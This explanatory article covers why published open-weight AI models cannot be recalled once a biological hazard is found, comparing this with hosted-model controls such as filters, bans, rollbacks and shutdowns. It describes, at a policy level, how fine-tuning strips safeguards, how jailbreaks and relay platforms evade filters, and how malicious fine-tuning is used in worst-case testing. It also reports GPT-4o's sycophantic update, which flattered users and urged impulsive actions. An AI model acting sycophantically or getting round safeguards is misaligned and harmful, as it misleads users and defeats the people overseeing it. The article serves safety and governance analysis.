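# Why released AI model weights cannot be recalled when a biological hazard is found later

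## Open weights, hosted models and biological risk

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, and anyone who has them can run the model. A hosted model stays on servers that its provider controls, and users can reach it only through those servers. This difference becomes critical when someone discovers a danger only after release. Help with biological weapons is among the gravest such dangers.

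Suppose a company publishes the weights of a new language model in March, after tests that found nothing alarming. Within weeks, thousands of people have copied the files onto their own machines, and some have posted altered versions. In September, a researcher tries a more demanding test and finds that the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, it could block the dangerous questions the same day or switch the model off. Because it released the weights, it can only take down its download page and publish a warning, neither of which disables the copies people already have.

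### What a release hands over

A finished model is, in practice, a set of files containing numbers called weights. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. People often call a published model "open source", though *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers keep back the training data or the full code. These missing parts hardly matter for recall, because the weights are what a user needs to run and alter the model.

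A company can keep a model entirely private, publish it in full, or offer access between these extremes, such as a chat application, an interface for other people's software, or a limited service for further training. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, the developer can revise its safety filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down entirely, but it can do none of this to a copy that someone else holds.

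Anyone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. Fine-tuning has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards. Whoever makes a model modified this way, called a derivative, can publish it without telling the original developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

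Some derivatives are weakened by accident, because fine-tuning even on harmless, commonly used data can erode safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. They add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, because one such group can fine-tune a model and share the result, though others would still need the hardware to run it.

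### Why people want open weights

Most of the benefits of open weights come from the same properties as the risks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of the case for these benefits. Outside researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings, test it for flaws and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some safety research needs this access, because an interface that returns only answers hides the internal workings. The permanence of a release also helps researchers. Companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them, but a downloaded copy stays available.

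Privacy is a more everyday reason. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and never send its records to a technology company. Groups with little money can build on a model they could not afford to train, including in languages and regions that the large developers neglect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of such uses and fell back on loosely comparable figures, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run.

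The argument about power is harder to quantify but may matter more. The provider of a hosted model alone decides what users may do with it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun on the uncomfortable position of companies that must make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Published weights let other people set different limits, and they make it easier to compete with the largest firms.

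Open weights do not guarantee these benefits. Tracing a model's biases to their origin requires the training data, which developers seldom publish, and outsiders may not inspect a model even when they can. The balance of benefits and risks also differs between models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if released, while others might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

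### Which safeguards survive a download

A provider that runs its own model can combine several safeguards. Of the five in common use, only refusal training sits inside the weights.

| Safeguard | How it works on a hosted model | Once someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training makes the model decline dangerous requests | Remains in the copy, but fine-tuning can remove it |
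| Input and output filters | Separate software checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones | Gone, unless the holder chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The provider looks for signs of misuse across many conversations | Gone, because the developer no longer sees the use |
| Identity checks | The provider finds out who a customer is before granting access | Gone for anyone who can obtain a copy |
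| Account bans | The provider cuts off people who break its rules | Gone, because running a copy requires no account |

A partial exception is that many people run open-weight models through commercial hosting services, which can filter and monitor use. But a user who objects can take the files elsewhere.

Developers can build another protection into the weights through data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives changes to the weights. Refusal training has low tamper resistance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that fine-tuning can often undo it cheaply.

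Safeguards on hosted models can also be evaded, and some of the best public evidence comes from a provider. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes five cases of biological research that concerned the company. In May 2026 one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers had also arranged to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. In another case the filters limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which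 gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and much of the work could equally serve vaccine research.

So a determined user can get around a provider's controls, at least for a while, but the provider can respond. Anthropic could ban the next set of accounts, adjust its filters and put tighter limits on biology in its newer models. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot add new controls to the copies people have already downloaded.

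### Withdrawing, updating and patching

Discussions of hazards found after release tend to confuse withdrawing, updating and patching a model. Withdrawing a model means no longer offering it, and updating it means releasing a new version. Patching means removing a fault from a system already in use, so an update works as a patch only if it removes the fault, and only on the machines where someone installs it.

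With a hosted model, one company does all of this for every user. It can also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Withdrawing an open-weight model only stops new downloads from the developer's own page. A recall would also have to end the use of copies that others already hold. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository for models. OpenAI cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded.

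An update to an open-weight model is easy to publish, but it reaches only the people who choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues stress. This makes a dangerous model harder to fix than ordinary software such as a web browser, whose users are usually the ones at risk from a fault and so have good reason to install the repair. Someone who wants a biological weapon will keep the old files because they contain the hazardous capability.

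### What makes a model bio-capable

"Bio-capable" describes a model that can give serious help with work on dangerous biological agents. The label has no agreed threshold and covers two rather different kinds of system.

Language models can explain the scientific literature, help to plan work and suggest why an experiment failed. This help includes some of the practical know-how that scientists usually acquire only at the bench. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop weapons. Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but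 the company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones. If that gap persists, downloadable models will soon have the abilities that providers now restrict with filters.

A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. It produces predictions or candidate designs rather than advice, and many candidates fail when scientists test them, so it is most useful to people who already have expertise and a laboratory. These tools are small compared with language models. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters (roughly, the number of values in the weights). The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in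 open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that such models are easier to train, share and modify than large language models, and that developers typically release them with open weights.

Irreversible release is already normal for biological design tools. In a 2025 survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, Webster and colleagues judged that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. A second survey found safeguards of any kind on only 3 per cent of 375 tools. The same tools speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, so restricting them would slow that work. Advisers and design tools are also becoming less distinct, since AI agents built on language models can now operate design tools for users who lack the training. How much this adds to the danger is unclear, and few researchers have studied it.

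### Uplift and marginal risk

The relevant measure of a model's biological risk is uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with the model than without it. A model may contain a great deal of biological knowledge without making anyone more dangerous. Researchers usually estimate uplift by giving the same task to people with the model and to a comparison group that can use the internet but not the model. Law and caution keep researchers away from real weapons work, so they often substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

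The results so far are mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier studies that found little or no effect, generally not statistically significant, and a later study in which models without safeguards helped substantially. The earlier studies had few participants, and models improve so quickly that any such result is soon out of date. Researchers also disagree about whether models mainly enable novices or speed up experts.

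Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built a method for assessing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, divides that method into six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, establishes the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, gathers evidence of what publishing the weights would add, asks how hard that addition is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found the research on several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, insufficient to say how much risk open models added. Models have improved a great deal since, so this finding is a weaker guide to the current danger than to the evidence available in 2024.

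The measure can miss a large cumulative increase in risk because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, every increase would look modest, but the total risk would have risen by 63 per cent. This weakness matters for open-weight releases because they cannot be undone.

### Two things nobody can reverse

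If a published model turns out to pose a biological hazard, nobody can recall the copies. When attackers exploit a software flaw, engineers can repair the machines, but people exposed to a new pathogen have to wait for vaccines and treatments, which take far longer to develop and deliver than a file takes to copy. The exposure window is the time from when a hazard becomes usable until either access ends or an effective defence is in place. The provider of a hosted model can shorten this window by cutting off access. Access to published weights does not end, so only a defence can close the window.

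Release is also irreversible. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any later date, but cannot turn published weights back into a hosted model. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem. Holding back therefore has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. But it also disadvantages the researchers, hospitals and small firms that go without the weights in the meantime.

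Even with a hosted model, a developer who cuts off a user cannot take back the help the model has already given. Anthropic banned a group that had used Claude to develop guided weapons, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. A hosted model also stays under the developer's control only while its weights stay secret. A thief could copy and publish them, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

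## Withdrawing a hosted model and withdrawing copied weights

The provider of a hosted model can respond to a reported hazard in stages, from tightening a filter or banning an account to restoring an earlier version or shutting the model down. A developer that has published the weights depends on other people to delete their copies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pulled a hosted model or an update to one within days of launch, and Microsoft tried to withdraw published weights within hours. The hosted versions went out of use, but people were still downloading Microsoft's weights two years later.

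### Reports, filters and bans

Providers learn of many faults through jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. To investigate a jailbreak, staff need records of what users asked. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days for this purpose when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the rule is a real drawback in its dealings with customers.

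Providers also have to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines a severity scale that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors would ask how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much work an attack would still need and how easily other people could find the technique. The first question applies the idea of marginal risk to a jailbreak instead of a release. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. The companies are writing the scale for cyberattacks, but assessors could ask the same four questions about biology.

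One defence is to tighten the filter, which is often a small AI system called a classifier. The provider can retrain it without changing the main model, and the new version applies to every user at once. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those requests and not the dangerous material.

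Banning an account does not affect other users, but it works only against people who cannot easily open another account. The relay operator that Anthropic banned in 2026 was back within days. A ban is therefore most useful alongside a tighter filter, which still applies when the same person returns under another name.

### The GPT-4o rollback

When a new version of a model is faulty, the provider can restore the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such rollback in unusual detail. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and by Friday every user had it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

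OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The bad update had been fully in place for about three days when the rollback began.

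OpenAI's tests before launch and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could then see how people were using the update, and it still had the older version ready to run.

A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. One update introduced sycophancy, but a model's knowledge of biology builds up over years of development. If several generations of a model turned out to have a dangerous ability, the provider might have to return to a much weaker version or shut the service down.

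### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it, apparently under export-control law, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this took a matter of hours. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

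The trigger was a concern about cyberattacks, not biology. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

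On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work.

The episode is a good demonstration of recall, because a company withdrew a leading model from all its users in an evening and returned it with a new safeguard. It is less clear how much the shutdown improved security. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the abilities described in the Amazon report could have found them in another model while Fable 5 was unavailable.

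A shutdown might remove more in biology. Anthropic judges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Switching off such a model would remove help that has no substitute, at least until another developer's model caught up.

The speed of the shutdown also worries people who depend on hosted models. Rozenshtein criticises the order as a letter without standards, based on disputed facts, and argues that Congress should set a proper process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Users of open weights do not face the danger of a sudden shutdown. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated, classified machines without any relationship with OpenAI.

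### Where a downloaded file goes

Developers usually first publish open weights on their own page at a model-sharing site. OpenAI put gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face in August 2025. A copy of the model's page made no later than March 2026 lists 4,624,125 downloads for the preceding month, well above the 3 million or so that Casper and colleagues had reported. One company's automated systems may download the same files many times, so downloads can outnumber users. But if one download in a thousand led to a lasting private copy, that month alone would have added more than 4,600 copies.

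Delisting a model removes it from a site so that visitors can no longer download it there. Delisting does less to limit access as copies of the files spread beyond the developer's page.

| Where the weights are | What delisting reaches | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's page | New downloads from that page | Every copy made earlier |
| A mirror, which is an unchanged copy on someone else's account | That mirror, if the site agrees to remove it | Mirrors on other accounts and sites |
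| A compressed copy | Each repackaged file that the site can find | Copies in other formats and places |
| A derivative | Models that the site can trace to the original | Models whose makers do not name the original |
| A company that runs the model for customers | That company's service, if it co-operates | Other companies' services |
| A private machine | Nothing | A working model |

People can mirror a model without any bad intent. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a copy of the model that the software company Red Hat keeps on its own Hugging Face account. Several other companies run the model for paying customers. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-120b* offers access to several of them through one service, which chooses a company for each request by price or speed. If one of these companies dropped the model, its customers could switch to another.

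Compression makes copies easier to store and run by recording each weight less precisely. In a common 16-bit format, the 117 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of them in about four bits each, which reduces the total to roughly 60 gigabytes and lets the model run on a single data-centre processor. Volunteers compress many other models and post the results under their own names. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how a site can take such models down one at a time, but removing one page usually leaves copies elsewhere. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, each repackaged 2.4 times on average.

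Derivatives spread the weights further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants and 146 in all, in a family that spanned five generations. Some derivatives are adapters, which store only the changes to a model and still need the original weights. The others are complete models and would still work if IBM deleted its own page. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models fine-tuned from other models, so a takedown limited to original models would miss a good deal of the use.

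Copied weights can end up on a private machine. They need no internet connection to run there, and the machine's owner may never learn that the developer has withdrawn the model.

### How use restrictions fade in derivatives

A developer can attach conditions to its weights, such as a ban on use for weapons, but many choose not to. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the files freely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the broad, unconditional rights in this licence leave no legal room for limits on later use.

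Where a developer does set licence conditions, they often disappear as others modify the model. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without such rules.

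Public evidence of a model's use restrictions becomes harder to find with each generation of derived models. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 2,142,823 model pages on Hugging Face. A restriction stays publicly visible only if each new uploader restates it, and the evidence of restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps away from the original model. Beyond seven generations, at least 80 per cent of the descendants lacked enough public information to show what restrictions applied.

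Both studies measured labels, from which it is hard to infer motives. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but an uploader may also have picked a default licence without thinking. For a biological hazard, the wording of the licence matters little, since it will not deter someone planning a weapon. The loss of records does more damage, because a site must find every descendant of a hazardous model before it can remove them all, and warnings can vanish along with the licence. A parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it.

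Sites have sometimes used licence terms to justify a takedown. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned to imitate the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a condition in the licence of one of the projects the model's maker had built on, which they could do because the connection to that project was still visible.

### Attempts to withdraw published weights

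The clearest attempt at a recall came in April 2024, when Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. In those few hours, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

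Commercial hosts were almost as quick. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the company had only just begun serving the model, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", when Microsoft withdrew it. A search for the original name would have missed this service. Novita AI still offered the model in October 2025, on a page titled *Microsoft WizardLM-2 8x22B*. People also kept downloading the re-uploaded weights. A July 2026 copy of the page for one re-upload, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, lists 9,808 downloads in the preceding month. By then the model was more than two years old and far behind the best open weights, so its capability alone does not explain the downloads.

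Mage-Flow, a small image generator, also remained available after the original disappeared from Hugging Face. Microsoft had released it under the MIT licence in July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). A user who had archived the files uploaded an unmodified copy, the community mirror *Mage-Flow*, and explained that the licence allowed it. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* holds versions repackaged for a popular image program, including a compressed one. People could keep these copies without breaking any rule, whatever the reason for the removal.

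Weights can also leak from a developer that never meant to publish them. In February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama model and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, and they spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then the model was effectively public.

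In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a serious allegation against her. This ended access to Gemma through AI Studio, but people could still download the weights elsewhere.

None of these cases involved a grave hazard. WizardLM-2 was withdrawn over a missed toxicity test, and many of the people who re-uploaded it would presumably take a credible warning of biological danger more seriously. Websites and commercial hosts would also have stronger reasons to act. The cases are therefore better evidence of how fast copies spread than of how much co-operation a serious warning would bring. But copies spread within a few hours, and a biological hazard may take months to discover.

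### What a partial recall can achieve

When a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues advise involving everyone who distributes or runs it in the response. They regard model-sharing sites and the companies that run models as the main points of control left after release. These organisations cannot recall the model, but together they can make it harder to find and use.

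The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls delisting a model a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. People who want to misuse a model for biology could fit either description. A novice who depends heavily on the model's advice may give up when the usual download link stops working, but an afternoon's search for a file is unlikely to deter someone prepared to spend months on laboratory work.

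Companies that run open-weight models for customers are probably the most useful allies in a partial recall. Many users depend on them for hardware, and they can stop serving a model the same day. They are easy to identify and contact, they have reputations to protect, and their customer accounts give investigators somewhere to start. But every important host has to take part, including those in other countries, because customers can move to any host that doesn't.

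Cost also limits private use of the largest models. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, so running it would take at least seven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few individuals own such equipment, but anyone with enough money can rent it from a cloud company, so identity checks at these companies could catch some dangerous users. However, a cloud company cannot tell from the rental alone what a customer intends to run, and a hospital that chose open weights for privacy would object to the company inspecting what it runs.

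Smaller copies of a model weaken the protection that hardware costs provide. Compression reduces the memory a model needs, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, so ordinary users could run an altered version that a better-equipped group has shared. A small copy usually loses some of the original's ability, and researchers would have to test each one to learn whether it keeps the dangerous part.

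Fingerprints could help sites find copies that no longer carry the original's name. Investigators can compare an unlabelled model's weights with those of known families to infer its parent. Developers can also hide a mark in the weights before release and look for it later. Someone trying to conceal a model's origin can defeat either method with some effort, but Tse and colleagues think such methods make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators trace a model afterwards. They would be most useful against the many derivatives whose makers were merely careless with the records. Sites cannot scan private disks, so these methods would not help them find copies stored there.

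A partial recall also creates problems. A public warning shows would-be attackers which files to look for, but if the weights are removed quietly, honest users don't learn of the hazard. Researchers also need the weights to study the hazard or build defences against it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open weights moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as easily as any other file, and contrasts both with the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, which inspectors can find and count. It proposes moving control to computer chips, with safeguards against political abuse such as approval by several countries, public logs and expiry dates.

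Delisting cannot contain a determined group, but it will still stop some people by making a dangerous file harder to find. If the hazard is real, the public loses little. The displacement argument against delisting is stronger when the evidence of danger is thin, because the public then loses a useful model while the people with most reason to misuse it keep their copies.

### Where hosted control falls short

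Control over a hosted model depends on filters that can fail. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone eventually to find universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. By the end of June 2026 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch. The company aims to make such techniques rare and difficult to develop, and to notice quickly when one works. A provider that detects misuse in time has a chance to stop it, which the publisher of open weights lacks.

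Users also keep the answers they received before a shutdown, which for Fable 5 meant three days' worth. This could matter a great deal in biology, because someone who already has the missing piece of a plan no longer needs the model. A fast shutdown still helps against a project that would need many months of advice.

If a thief published a hosted model's weights, the provider would be in Meta's position after the Llama leak. It could still switch off its own service, but that would mainly affect its law-abiding customers.

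The drawbacks of strict filters are the most visible, and in biology they affect the scientists who could benefit most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a user who asked about a laboratory result or a symptom would often receive an answer from a less capable model. The company reasoned that a broad filter would let everyone else use Fable 5 immediately, while waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

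In August 2026, with advice from outside experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

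A filter that checks only a few questions may be unable to tell legitimate biology from an attempt to cause harm, partly because legitimate work can also involve dangerous material. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A sophisticated attacker will also try to make harmful questions look like legitimate ones. Identity checks offer a way round this problem. Anthropic has introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several of its models with more permissive safeguards. Researchers outside such a programme must accept the weaker answers or use open weights.

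## Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it needs to find any serious hazard before release. Testing only the version it plans to release is not enough, because people who download the model can change it. A model that refuses all dangerous questions at release may still contain the knowledge to answer them.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains how the models in use come to differ from the one that was tested. The developer tests one set of weights, but other people then fine-tune those weights and use the new versions, which nobody has to check first. Removing safety training can take only a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing power, so a model that passed its tests may soon have derivatives that would have failed them.

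*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the dangerous capabilities of models with and without their safeguards. In tests of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size. Both families are now old, but the pattern is a reason to expect that tests of safeguarded models will miss more as models improve.

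Worst-case testing is meant to measure what those tests miss. Before release, the developer makes an altered copy of the model, as an attacker might, by removing the safeguards and deliberately strengthening the dangerous abilities. The developer then measures what the copy can do and keeps that copy private.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, called malicious fine-tuning, for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those estimates didn't account for anything an attacker might do to the weights after release.

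OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions that the company wanted to answer. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

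The team imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, the ability to collect biological data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods.

The researchers first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. During this training, the model could search the web while it worked on biological problems from public collections, OpenAI's own material and a set made for the study. The new set concentrated on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early trials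 had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at this task.

The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below the High level. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

A model's refusals are a poor guide to what it can do after fine-tuning. On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. The fine-tuned version beat the expert score, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 per cent.

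The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open models, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on finding errors. Its lead was clearest on a new troubleshooting test built from 52 procedures that scientists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the model performed about as well on these as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

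OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI strengthened its own model but not the other open models in the comparison, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. This makes the conclusion about marginal risk more convincing. The study is less reassuring about how easily an attacker could repeat the work. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Removing refusals is inexpensive, so an attacker could probably get part of the gain without OpenAI's resources.

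### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of SecureBio's four tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers still use in 2026. Its questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses, especially why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed them. The subject matter could aid misuse as well as medicine, but the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

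Each question in the recommended format offers between four and ten statements, and to get any credit the test-taker has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who guessed true or false at random for each statement would, on average, get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024.

Experts averaged 22 per cent on the original test, and 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions in the 2026 version that need no image. These scores are low partly because an expert who judges nine statements out of ten correctly gets no marks for the question.

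A high score is good evidence that a model has practical knowledge that virologists use. It cannot show whether the model would answer a harmful request, whether anyone could carry out its advice in a laboratory, or whether the advice would make a person more likely to succeed. Outscoring experts on a written test therefore does not make a model equal to a virologist, who also has manual skill and can see what is happening in the dish.

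Scores from different years are also hard to compare. OpenAI used 101 text-only questions from an earlier version of the test, so a 2026 score ten points above a 2025 one does not establish a ten-point improvement.

### Inkling without its refusals

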